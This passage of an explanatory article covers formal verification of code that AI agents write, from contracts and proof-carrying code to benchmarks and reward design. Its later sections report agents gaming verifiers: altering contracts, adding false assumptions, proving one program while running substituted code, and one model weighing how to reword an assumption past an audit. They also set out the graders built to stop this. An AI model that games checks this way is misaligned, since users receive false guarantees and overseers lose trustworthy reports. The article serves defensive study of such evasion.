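for every k: 0 ≤ k < i ⇒ a[k] ≠ x
i ≥ n - 1  or  a[i] = x           (the loop test has failed)
i < n  and  a[i] ≠ x              (clause 2 is false)
```

One solution is n = 1, i = 0, a = [7] and x = 5. Running the code confirms that this is a counterexample, since Find looks for 5 in [7] and returns position 0. Once the agent corrects the loop test, the third line becomes "i ≥ n or a[i] = x". Each half now contradicts the fourth line, so the list has no solution, which proves clause 2 for arrays of every length.

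Some counterexamples are false alarms. Suppose the loop test is correct but the agent leaves out the second half of the invariant. The solver can then return the array [5, 5], x = 5 and i = 1 as a counterexample to clause 3. The real program would have stopped at position 0, but the shortened invariant doesn't rule out i = 1. The agent should repair the invariant here and leave the code unchanged.

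It is safe to let the agent write loop invariants, because a bad invariant can't get a wrong program accepted. If an invariant is false, the proof that it holds will fail, either on entry to the loop or after some pass. If it is true but useless, the postcondition remains unproved.

The solver can also stop without an answer. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for verification. The solvers could not prove two kinds of obligation, one about indexing bytes and one about transposing an 8 × 8 block of bits. They reported these as open and did not indicate how to prove them. The agents proved both in Isabelle, which belongs to a different family of tools.

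### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus and GNATprove (the verifier for SPARK) rely on solvers. Dafny translates a program for a lower-level verifier, Boogie, which passes the obligations to the solver Z3. Verus does similar work for Rust. GNATprove uses the Why3 platform, which can try several solvers on the same obligation. In each case the programmer writes contracts, invariants and sometimes intermediate facts, and the solver checks the obligations automatically. When the solver reports that no counterexample exists, the verifier normally accepts the answer without a proof, so a bug in the solver could cause it to accept an incorrect program.

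Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle require an explicit proof. A person, a search program or a language model may produce it, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows one of its rules. For clause 2, the proof splits the third line of the corrected list into its two cases. The first, i ≥ n, contradicts i < n, and the second, a[i] = x, contradicts a[i] ≠ x. Mistakes in whatever found the proof can waste time, but they can't make a false statement pass unless the kernel is also wrong.

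Using a proof assistant usually takes more work, because someone has to construct steps that a solver would have found unaided. Philipp's combination avoids most of that work by using solvers for most obligations and a proof assistant for the few left over.

### Checks that stay in the program

Programs in Eiffel, Meyer's language, can check their contracts as they run. Compiler options let the developer turn checking off, check only preconditions, or also check postconditions and invariants. A failed check raises an exception. Ada has had preconditions and postconditions, written `Pre` and `Post`, since its 2012 version. A failed condition also raises an exception if the program's settings enable checking. GNATprove uses the same conditions, so a team can prove some routines and leave run-time checks on in others.

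C++ is now adding contracts too. In C++26, the first two clauses of Find could look like this:

```cpp
std::size_t find(const std::vector<int>& a, const int x)
    post(i : i <= a.size())
    post(i : i == a.size() || a[i] == x);
```

In an example from C++ Stories' *C++26 Contracts* (2026), a caller breaks a precondition by asking for element 10 of a three-element list. When compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, the program stops with a message giving the function, the line and the failed condition. But the language also allows a compiler to report the violation and carry on, or to ignore the condition, so a contract in the source code may not be checked at all.

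Even when a team turns checking on, a check may not run. think-cell's *Trip Report* describes two files that use the same small function, one compiled with checks and one without. The linker, which joins the compiled files into one program, may keep only one copy of the function. If it keeps the unchecked copy, the file compiled with checks runs the function without them.

The dispute over contracts has delayed the C++26 standard. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that the first international approval ballot failed, and that five national bodies voted against C++26 because of contracts, though they had not raised concerns about them before. In November 2026 the committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to resubmit the standard with contracts still in it. It also added a label, `enforced`, which a programmer can attach to a single condition. If that condition is violated,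 execution may not continue, whatever settings the rest of the program uses. A second ballot is due to follow.

For code written by an agent, that label is a clear improvement, since a check that a build setting can silently remove is a weak limit. Any check at run time still has other problems. It can take far more work than the routine itself. Binary search needs about 20 comparisons for a million sorted elements, but checking the precondition that they *are* sorted takes 999,999. Checking clause 3 means looking again at every element before the answer. A postcondition is evaluated too late to undo anything the routine has done, such as sending an email, and is never evaluated if the routine loops forever. A check inside one run also can't establish noninterference, because that property compares two runs.

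### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee worked on a problem very similar to the one coding agents pose. An operating system can run faster if applications install small pieces of their own code inside it, but a faulty or malicious piece could damage the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that the producer of the code should have to prove it safe. The receiver could then check the proof without knowing or trusting the producer.

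The receiver first publishes a safety policy. It contains the logical rules that a proof may use, a precondition that the receiver guarantees when it calls the code, and a procedure for turning machine code into a proof obligation. The policy may also include a postcondition. The producer computes the obligation for its program, proves it, and sends the program with the proof. The receiver recomputes the obligation from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it.

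Necula and Lee's small example is a table inside the operating system. Each entry has a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data value. A program may read its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The address of the entry is in r0, one of the processor's storage slots (registers). This program adds 1 to the data if it is allowed to:

```
1   r1 := r0 + 8
2   r0 := memory[r0 + 8]       load the data
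3   r2 := memory[r1 - 8]       load the tag
4   r0 := r0 + 1
5   if r2 = 0, skip line 6
6   memory[r1] := r0           store the new data
7   return
```

The obligation comes from working backwards, as with Dijkstra's weakest precondition. Line 6 requires that the address in r1 be writable. Line 5 limits that requirement to the case where the tag is not zero, and the two loads require readable addresses. In terms of the original r0, the producer has to prove three things:

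```
r0 + 8 is readable
r0 + 8 - 8 is readable
if the tag at r0 + 8 - 8 is not 0, then r0 + 8 is writable
```

All three follow from the precondition, given that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Proving that equation takes a separate rule, because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around and the equation holds only if r0 starts as a valid register value. Necula and Lee's system found the proof automatically, and the receiver checked it in 1.4 milliseconds. If the programmer had forgotten line 5, the obligation would have required r0 + 8 to be writable in every case. The precondition doesn't imply that, so the producer would have had no proof to send.

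The receiver recomputes the proof obligation from the code, so it does not need a signature to detect tampering. Changing the code usually changes the obligation, and the old proof no longer proves it. If an altered program still passes, it also obeys the policy. The proof checker took about five pages of C, which is short enough for a receiver that does not trust it to write its own.

The main experiment used packet filters, small routines that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether an application should receive it. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, so every filter had to finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

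| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The usual method at the time, the BSD Packet Filter, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The proved filters needed no such checks and were about ten times faster than the interpreted ones, and about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved over the interpreter made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on this network.

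Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, several thousand times as long as checking one. None of the filters had loops. A 39-instruction checksum routine did, and Necula and Lee had to write its loop invariants by hand. They considered this the main obstacle to automating proofs for general programs. *Proof-Carrying Code*, which Necula published the following year, shows how the producer can send loop invariants along with the program. The receiver doesn't have to trust them, because the proof must also show that they hold.

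### Safe code that does the wrong job

A safety policy is a contract, but it usually requires very little of the results. The postcondition for the packet filters was "true", so a filter consisting of a single return instruction would have met the policy, although it examines no packets and returns whatever is already in r0 as its verdict. Necula's 1997 example, a routine that adds up the numbers in a list, has the same gap. Its postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that always returned 0 would pass.

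In exchange, one policy can serve many programs. The same rules covered all four filters and would cover a new one, whereas a full contract would have to define which packets each filter should accept. The method also allows stronger postconditions. Necula and Lee suggest, for example, requiring a program to release a lock before it returns.

Philipp's software shows the same difference thirty years later. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations, but for the post-quantum encryption schemes and the network protocols, these were mostly proofs that the code had no run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds reads. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving session keys. Every obligation still passed, because none of them covered the order of the fields. A test against OpenSSH, an independent implementation with the correct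 order, exposed the error when the first encrypted packet failed.

### The trusted base

A proof also depends on things outside it, called the trusted base, which must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For proof-carrying code, the trusted base includes the safety policy, the program that computes the obligations, the proof checker and the processor. It does not include a compiler, because the proof is about the machine code itself.

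Philipp's trusted base is larger. The proofs are about Ada source code, so a bug in the ordinary compiler could invalidate them. GNATprove doesn't examine the code that obtains random numbers or handles network connections. It checks only that the rest of the program uses that code as its contracts require. The verifier, its solvers and the contracts also have to be correct. In this project, the agent wrote the contracts and a person reviewed them.

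Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems whose developers had proved them correct. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months, the team read code, ran tests and simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that coordinate the servers. That is a good result for proof, since such protocols are hard to get right. The team also counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, but those systems were much larger and had many more users, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

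Eleven of the 16 bugs were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Verdi's code relied on each network read returning a whole request, and crashed when one returned only part. It also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. In another case, a recursive function that came from a verified program ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was valid, but it didn't rule out this failure because it assumed unlimited memory.

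Two bugs were in the specifications. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not regard it as a bug, because they had a different understanding of the guarantee they had proved. In a Chapar example, a check meant to detect inconsistent data repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

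The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools, though not in the parts that reason about proofs. The worst was in the build script that ran Dafny on IronFleet's files. If the solver crashed, the script read the line reporting no errors, ignored the crash message after it, and built the program, even if the program asserted "false". IronFleet's own download could trigger this because it paired a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, which kept the solver from starting. Running out of memory could also trigger it. Fonseca and colleagues remark that the correctness of such tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. But an agent could benefit from this bug without being adversarial. If it kept submitting code until the script reported success, a single solver crash could get incorrect code accepted.

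## What must the agent be unable to change?

A separate contract limits an agent only if the verifier checks the program the agent delivers against the original contract. An agent that can edit files can get around this by changing the contract, telling the verifier to assume the hard part without proof, or proving one program and delivering another. In each case, the verifier reports success, but the user doesn't get the guarantee they asked for.

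An agent can invalidate the check without intending to deceive. Ma and colleagues, who train language models against verifiers, check every submission for changes to the contract and for unproved assumptions. Before training, 10% to 45% of submissions failed this check, depending on model size. Some failures are slips. In one logged episode, a model had to add loop invariants to a routine that picks the even numbers out of an array, and its third submission left out the routine. The verifier reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The model's first submission had failed the check because it replaced one kind of loop with another, so the percentages also include some forbidden edits to code.

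### Freezing the contract

A frozen contract is one that the agent can read but not alter, and that the grader restores from the original before checking. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software repositories in Lean that uses frozen contracts. The team translated 13 repositories from other verification languages and 30 from Python projects. They contain 743 interfaces (the names and types of functions that the agent has to write) and 2,705 specifications that the agent has to prove its code meets.

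Each specification is a predicate over any implementation, which means a statement with a blank where the code goes. In one example, the repository is a small bank and an implementation is a bundle of three functions. In simplified notation, one of the bank's specifications is:

```
Spec(impl):  for every id and ledger,
                 impl.accountExists(id, ledger) = false
                 ⇒ impl.getBalance(id, impl.createAccount(id, ledger)) = 0
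```

Spec requires a new account to start with a balance of zero. The agent writes its own bundle and proves that it satisfies Spec. An agent can also use this form to prove that no implementation could satisfy a specification, and in Vero such a proof counts as evidence of a fault in the benchmark.

Preventing the agent from changing a contract does not make the contract stronger. The bank's specification depends on the agent's own functions, so if `accountExists` returns true for every id, the condition never applies and `createAccount` can do anything and still meet the specification. For the Python projects, Ye and colleagues therefore constrain each interface with several interacting specifications. An agent completes a repository only if it proves all of them.

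In Vero, the agent works in a full copy of the repository, where markers enclose the parts it may fill in. The first layer of the grader copies only those parts into a clean original and compiles the result, so it discards the change if the agent has weakened a specification or deleted an obligation anywhere else. Strelbytska and colleagues do much the same in the benchmark version of TLA-Verus. Each file consists of a 755-line library of definitions, the problem, and an empty proof. The model returns only the proof, and the test program attaches it to the original text.

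The grader can easily restore the original contract when the agent's work goes in a fixed place. If the agent hands in a whole file, the grader has to compare the file's contract with the original. Ma and colleagues' comparison ignores layout and the order of independent clauses, but it rejects any clause that the agent has added, dropped or changed. It has to reject additions because an extra precondition makes the contract easier to satisfy.

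*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser comparison for agents that write Dafny. The original clauses must all appear among the submitted file's clauses, but the agent may add others because helper routines need their own contracts. On its own, this test would also accept an extra precondition on the main routine. If an agent added one that restricted Find to empty arrays, the three original clauses would remain, and a program that always returns 0 would verify. AxDafny's rules forbid changing the specification, but a language model that reviews the file after the fixed checks would have to catch this change.

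A contract's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. If a postcondition requires that an array be "sorted", an agent could redefine "sorted" so that every array qualifies. Restoring the original file undoes that, but in Lean a new declaration can also override what a standard symbol such as ≤ means, even in specifications the agent never touched. Vero's grader therefore checks the agent's new declarations for a definition that ignores its inputs and a priority setting that displaces the standard definition. It rejects any declaration that has both and has a language model judge those that have only one.

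The same precautions work on a much larger scale. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts had already vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, so nobody had to read the whole proof to find out what it proved. An altered library could have given the same statement a different meaning, but Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the check matched the official copy byte for byte.

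### Assuming the answer

An agent can also leave the contract unchanged but avoid proving it. Verification languages have legitimate features, called escape hatches, that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. Ma and colleagues sort them into three families: assumptions that the solver takes as true, axioms and lemmas that come without a proof, and directives that exclude part of the program from verification. A single false assumption lets any program pass, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

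The usual defence is to search the agent's file for known escape hatches. TLA-Verus also looks for ones the agent has renamed or wrapped in a macro. But a search finds only what is on its list, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their own check depends on how good the list is for each language.

Lean allows a more reliable check because it can list every axiom a proof depends on, including those used by the theorems it relies on. The second layer of Vero's grader accepts a proof only if this list contains no axioms other than three standard ones in Lean's logic. These are a form of the axiom of choice, an axiom that makes equivalent statements equal, and an axiom that makes objects equal when a definition groups them together. An unfinished proof fails because Lean records each gap as an additional axiom.

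This layer rejected 368 specification outcomes, mostly because of one legitimate tactic (a command that builds a proof). The tactic compiles the claim, runs it as a program, and records the result as an axiom, so the kernel never checks the calculation. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to show that converting each number below 58 to a character and back returns the same number. The claim is true, and trying all 58 cases is a sensible way to establish it, but the run lost 28 of the repository's 53 specifications because of the tactic. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, although the main text of *Vero* describes 14% of the strongest agent's unproved specifications as "rejected as cheating".

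The strict rule is still justified. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the tactic adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every piece of substitute code that a library provides to make a definition run faster. If a substitute computes something different from the definition, the tactic can prove a false statement, and an agent may be able to write such a substitute itself. The Lean Language Reference considers the tactic generally trustworthy inside vetted tools, but it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones.

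### Proving one program and running another

Ye and colleagues found what they consider the most consequential evasion while developing a repository for shortest paths. The agent had to write a function that returns the length of the shortest route between two points. It defined the function as whatever length the specification counts as correct, which Lean permits even though such a definition gives no way to compute the answer. This made the proof of correctness trivial. The agent then had the compiler substitute an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, about which it had proved nothing.

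The algorithm happened to give the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 generated graphs, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the switch. A stronger contract would not have helped either, because even though Find's contract allows exactly one answer for every input, an agent could still define the result as "the position that satisfies the three clauses" and run other code. The defence has to be in the grader, which now rejects substitute code anywhere in the agent's implementation and gives no credit for the run.

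In other cases the task itself creates the gap between the two programs. SWE-Proof, one of Ma and colleagues' training sets, pairs 500 issues from Python projects with formal models of the behaviour that a fix requires. In one experiment, agents had to write a program, prove that it satisfied the model, and also write a patch for the real project. The verifier checked only the first program, and no proof connected it to the patch. Even after training, agents completed the proof in 88% of held-out cases but fixed the issue in only 73%, judged by tests they never saw.

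Those tests also needed protection, so the grader applied each patch to a fresh copy of the project and discarded any edits to test files, test settings, packaging or start-up scripts. This prevented an agent from improving its result by changing how the tests ran.

### Making evasion score badly

A grader that decides whether to accept finished code can simply reject these evasions. In training, the grader also has to rank failed attempts, because the model learns from the differences between their scores. With their penalties filled in, Ma and colleagues' formula is:

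```
score  =  Ω
          - 1   if the contract has changed
          - 3   if the proof uses a new escape hatch
          + 2   if the program verifies and neither penalty applies
```

Here Ω is the weighted share of the proof obligations that the program meets, from 0 to 1. When the agent has to write the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions ½, and loop invariants and termination ¼. The environment counts the obligations before the agent starts, so the agent can't raise Ω by adding easy ones.

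Suppose the only obligations for Find were its three postconditions. The faulty loop from the previous section, which stops one element too early, fails clause 2 and satisfies the others. The formula then gives these scores:

| Submission | Verifier's verdict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct loop with a full proof | accepted | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Faulty loop, clause 2 left unproved | rejected | 2/3 |
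| Faulty loop, clause 2 deleted | accepted | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Faulty loop, clause 2 assumed | accepted | 1 − 3 = −2 |

An honest failure scores slightly higher than either of the evasions that the verifier accepts, although a program that verifies against an altered contract can tie at 0 with an honest attempt that proves nothing. This ranking matters because training compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Early in training, honest attempts at hard tasks rarely verify, while programs with weakened contracts usually do. If those programs kept the bonus for verifying, they would often be the best attempts in their groups, and the model would learn to edit contracts.

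An agent that submits nothing scores −1.5. Without that penalty, a model could learn to stop submitting, since most early attempts score near zero. Using an escape hatch scores −2 or lower. In an episode Ma and colleagues describe, the contract required a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y − x > 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model found this counterexample and inserted a false assumption, and the verifier then reported that every obligation had been proved. The audit also found a declaration missing, so the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. The verifier's verdict alone would have given +3.

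In its next turn, the model considered whether rewording the assumption would get it past the check. No program could have been verified against that contract without cheating. Vero's option to prove a specification impossible would have given the model a legitimate way to finish the task.

### Why some escape hatches have to stay

The simplest policy would be to ban escape hatches. AxDafny bans a fixed list of them, including assumptions and routines implemented outside Dafny. The ban works there because the tasks are textbook programs and competition problems, which don't need to interact with the outside world.

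Software that uses a network or controls a device has to call code that the verifier can't examine. Strelbytska and colleagues note that escape hatches exist to state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. Philipp's SPARK project needed them for its sockets (the endpoints of network connections), so banning them outright would have been wrong. After an agent used one to suppress failing proof obligations, Philipp relied on written instructions and human review rather than a ban.

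TLA-Verus and the audit by Ma and colleagues avoid this problem with an automatic rule that allows escape hatches already in the task and rejects any that the agent adds. A total ban would not work for SWE-Proof, whose formal models contain an average of one declared axiom for every two tasks.

| System | How the contract stays fixed | Which escape hatches it rejects | Role of a second language model |
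| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vero (Ye and colleagues) | Copies the agent's parts into a clean original | Any axiom beyond the permitted ones, and substitute code | Judges suspicious declarations |
| Integrity audit (Ma and colleagues) | Compares the contract and rejects any change | Any that the agent adds | None |
| AxDafny (Breen and colleagues) | Requires all the original clauses to be present | Everything on a fixed list | Looks for other evasions |
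| TLA-Verus proof pipeline (Strelbytska and colleagues) | Compares the structure of the whole task | Any that the agent adds | Reviews each proof before it is merged |

If the agent may use only the original escape hatches, someone must decide in advance what the code may rely on. If Find had to read its array from a socket, the contract's author would supply a small wrapper around the socket and state what each read returns. The agent could call the wrapper but not change it or add another. If it later needed a different outside service, it would have to ask. The wrapper's contract also has to be true, because the verifier assumes it without proof. Verdi crashed because of a false assumption of this kind about network reads.

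### Protecting the checker

All these checks are useless if the agent can edit the checking program or record its own verdict. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that agents working unattended normally have administrator rights, which makes this a practical risk. Their TLA-Verus pipeline gives separate accounts to the agent that writes proofs, the model that reviews them, and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper. The proof writer can add work to a development branch, but only the gatekeeper can merge it into the main branch, after the work passes the automatic checks and the reviewer accepts it.

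The gatekeeper records each verdict in a log that the proof writer can read but not change. Every entry has a digital signature and a fingerprint of the entry before it, so a deletion would show. The signing key is in a file that the proof writer can't open.

Even compiling a proof can be dangerous, because a Lean file can contain commands that run during compilation and do anything the user's account allows. For high-risk cases, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof, and checks it outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't interfere. It also compares the theorem with a statement the user has written in a trusted file. Proofs that rely on the compile-and-run tactic can't pass, because the checker has no access to Lean's compiler.

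The checker itself may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might look for such a bug and exploit it to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building checkers that are themselves formally verified. By the evening of the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Sutherland had two independently written checkers accepting all of it. An agent would have to find a flaw in each checker to get a false proof past both.

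## How often do agents meet a contract fixed in advance?

*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) collected 12,504 contracts and tested whether language models could write code and prove that it met them. At least one model solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. By October 2026, the best agents solved nearly all tasks of this kind on several established tests of single routines. Whole repositories were harder, and the proof did not always cover the code the agent delivered.

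### Single routines

The 2025 tasks differed between languages, which might explain part of the gap between Dafny and Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) avoided this problem by stating the same contracts for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In February 2026, the best models met 40.3% of the contracts in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant and leaves most of the proof to the model.

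The best Lean score on these contracts had risen to 76 out of 77 by October, partly through better ways of organising the work. In August, *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported reaching 48.1% with Claude Opus 4.7 by having the agent plan its program and its proof together. The paper's example is a routine that returns the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same steps. Another version goes through the list while remembering the largest number so far, but the agent then has to find and prove a more general statement that covers any remembered starting value. An agent that writes the code first may discover this only after its proof has failed.

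The October score comes from *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), in which one agent coordinates many others. An agent that cannot prove a statement reports why, such as a counterexample it has found. The coordinator can then correct the statement, change the whole plan, or send the code back for repair. Earlier systems tended to split a statement they could not prove into smaller ones, even when it was false. The models and budgets also changed between February and October, so the rise is not due to these methods alone.

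Proving that code meets its contract used to be the bottleneck. On VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-competition problems in Rust published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote code from an English description that passed the tests for 92% of the problems. Given the contract and working code, it produced a valid Verus proof on the first attempt for only 14%. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated all 1,007 problems into Lean, turning their contracts into 1,325 theorems (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof.

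The two results are not directly comparable because Opus 5.5 could revise each proof up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also tested it in the benchmark's own Verus format, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. In a small trial on ten of the Lean theorems, three other new models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) proved all ten at every effort setting, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none. The agents did not write the code in any of these tests, so the results cover only proofs.

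Harder proof tasks still exist. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a prover on Claude Fable 5 that proved or refuted all 189 tasks in another benchmark, Verina. They then generated new statements about Rust programs, whose proofs must also deal with details such as arithmetic overflow. In October 2026, the prover proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 of these statements within 30 minutes each. They had deliberately made some of the generated statements false, so a perfect score may have been impossible.

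### Whole repositories

In a repository, a proof about one function may rely on facts about several others, so changing a function can break proofs elsewhere. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues gave four agent configurations 90 minutes to write both the code and the proofs for each of the 43 repositories in Vero.

| Agent | Repositories fully solved | Specifications passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort tested | 27 of 43 | 87.3% |
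| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 47.0% |

Users can judge whether the code is safe to accept only from the first column. If an agent is given correct code and asked for proofs, an unproved specification means only that a proof is missing, but if the agent also wrote the code, the code itself may be wrong. For example, an agent writing banking software might prove that new accounts start at zero but fail to prove that each deposit reaches the right account, which is the specification that would have caught lost money. Proving easy specifications can also raise the pass rate without making the repository more trustworthy.

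The failures are heavily concentrated in a minority of repositories. GPT-5.5 fully solved well over half of the repositories. If each specification had an independent 87.3% chance of passing, it would fully solve a repository with 63 specifications, the average number, only about once in 5,000 attempts. Ye and colleagues also ran each configuration with the reference code supplied, which makes eight sets of results. 219 specifications remained unproved in all eight, all of them in ten repositories.

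The hard specifications cover every state that a sequence of calls can reach, as a small blockchain contract called piggybank shows. In all eight sets of results, agents met the same 17 of its specifications and failed the same six. The 17 each concern a single call, such as the rule that inserting a negative amount must fail. The six concern all reachable states, such as the rule that the contract's own record of its balance always matches the blockchain's. To prove these six, an agent has to find a statement that every call preserves, which is much like finding a loop invariant, with calls in place of passes through a loop.

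Some agents might have succeeded with more time. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-5.5 left 7 of 79 specifications unproved in a contract that records deposits, all because the same intermediate result was missing. In the August evaluation it proved all 79. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were often still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out. Scores for single routines rose quickly afterwards, so 27 out of 43 probably understates what the newest models can do.

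### Simpler code for the same contract

An agent that writes its own code can choose code that is easy to prove. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced the reference algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. In these cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the reference code.

Three of the five concern the same task, assigning each of several workers a different job at the lowest total cost. The reference code does this in 409 lines with the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but uses elaborate bookkeeping. A proof has to connect that bookkeeping to the cost of the final answer at every step. With this code, every configuration proved the same 12 of 19 specifications, and the seven failures included the claim that the answer has the lowest cost. When the agents could write their own code, three configurations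 submitted 164 lines that try every assignment and keep the one with the lowest cost. This program nearly restates the postcondition, so the proof is much simpler, and all 19 specifications passed.

The program would be useful only for the smallest inputs. With 20 workers, there are about 2.4 quintillion assignments to try. The Hungarian algorithm's work grows roughly with the cube of the number of workers, and 20 cubed is 8,000.

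In the other two cases, the agent replaced a handwritten routine with a call to the merge sort in Lean's library, which comes with proofs. Many programmers would consider that an improvement. The same choice between two versions of Find comes up in another repository, a library of sorted lists. The reference code there uses binary search, and GPT-5.5 proved 24 of the 49 specifications for it. When GPT-5.5 used its own linear scan instead, it proved all 49.

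None of these agents broke a rule, because the contracts did not limit running time. In June 2026, an agent from Breen and colleagues met 56.4% of 250 contracts for competition problems in Dafny, with up to 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.5 met 11.6% in a single attempt. To measure how much the lack of a limit on running time can matter, Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the original competition tests on them.

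| Difficulty | Verified, of 100 | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory | Gave a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 | 0 |

None of the 127 programs gave a wrong answer, as one would hope from a proof, but 89 of them would have failed in the competition. This is partly because some algorithms were slow and partly because Dafny's Python output handles sets and maps more slowly than ordinary Python does.

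A time bound in the contract would exclude slow programs but make the proof harder. After seeing agents satisfy contracts with exponential-time code, Li, Yang and colleagues instead added to each task a plain-English instruction about the algorithm or its speed, and counted a solution only if it followed the instruction. In Maestro, a second agent rejects code it judges too slow, but the proof still shows only that the code's answers are correct.

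A team could also treat the slow program as the contract. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) had agents search for a faster implementation and prove it equivalent to the existing program. A team could therefore accept the exhaustive search first and ask for a faster replacement later. The agent would still have to do the difficult proof, but it could start from a verified program.

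### Training against a verifier

The results so far come mostly from general-purpose models given better tools. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues showed that training can bring a much smaller model close to their performance. They used the scoring formula that rewards partial proofs and penalises changed contracts and new assumptions. Their largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters. The table shows the share of held-out tasks on which each model's code and proof passed both the verifier and the integrity audit.

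| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DafnyBench | 66.1% | 93.5% | 97.6% |
| SWE-Proof | 56.3% | 100% | 97.3% |

The reward formula accounts for much of the gain. When Ma and colleagues kept everything else the same but rewarded only complete success, the model reached 71.0% on DafnyBench. If every attempt at a task fails, they all get the same score under this reward, and the model learns nothing from the task. Training the model to imitate reference proofs lowered its score to 53.2%.

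A second model, which Ma and colleagues had trained only to supply missing loop invariants and other proof steps, also helped. Whenever the agent submitted a program, this model wrote a new proof for it, and the better of the two versions counted toward the score. Without the second model, the final scores were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

The final scores are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues picked the version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks. The perfect score also covers many tasks with little to prove. For 243 of the 500 SWE-Proof issues, the verifier can prove correct code without help. But the training seems to have taught a general skill. The model's score rose from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Rust tasks, even though the training included neither Rust nor the verifier used for those tasks.

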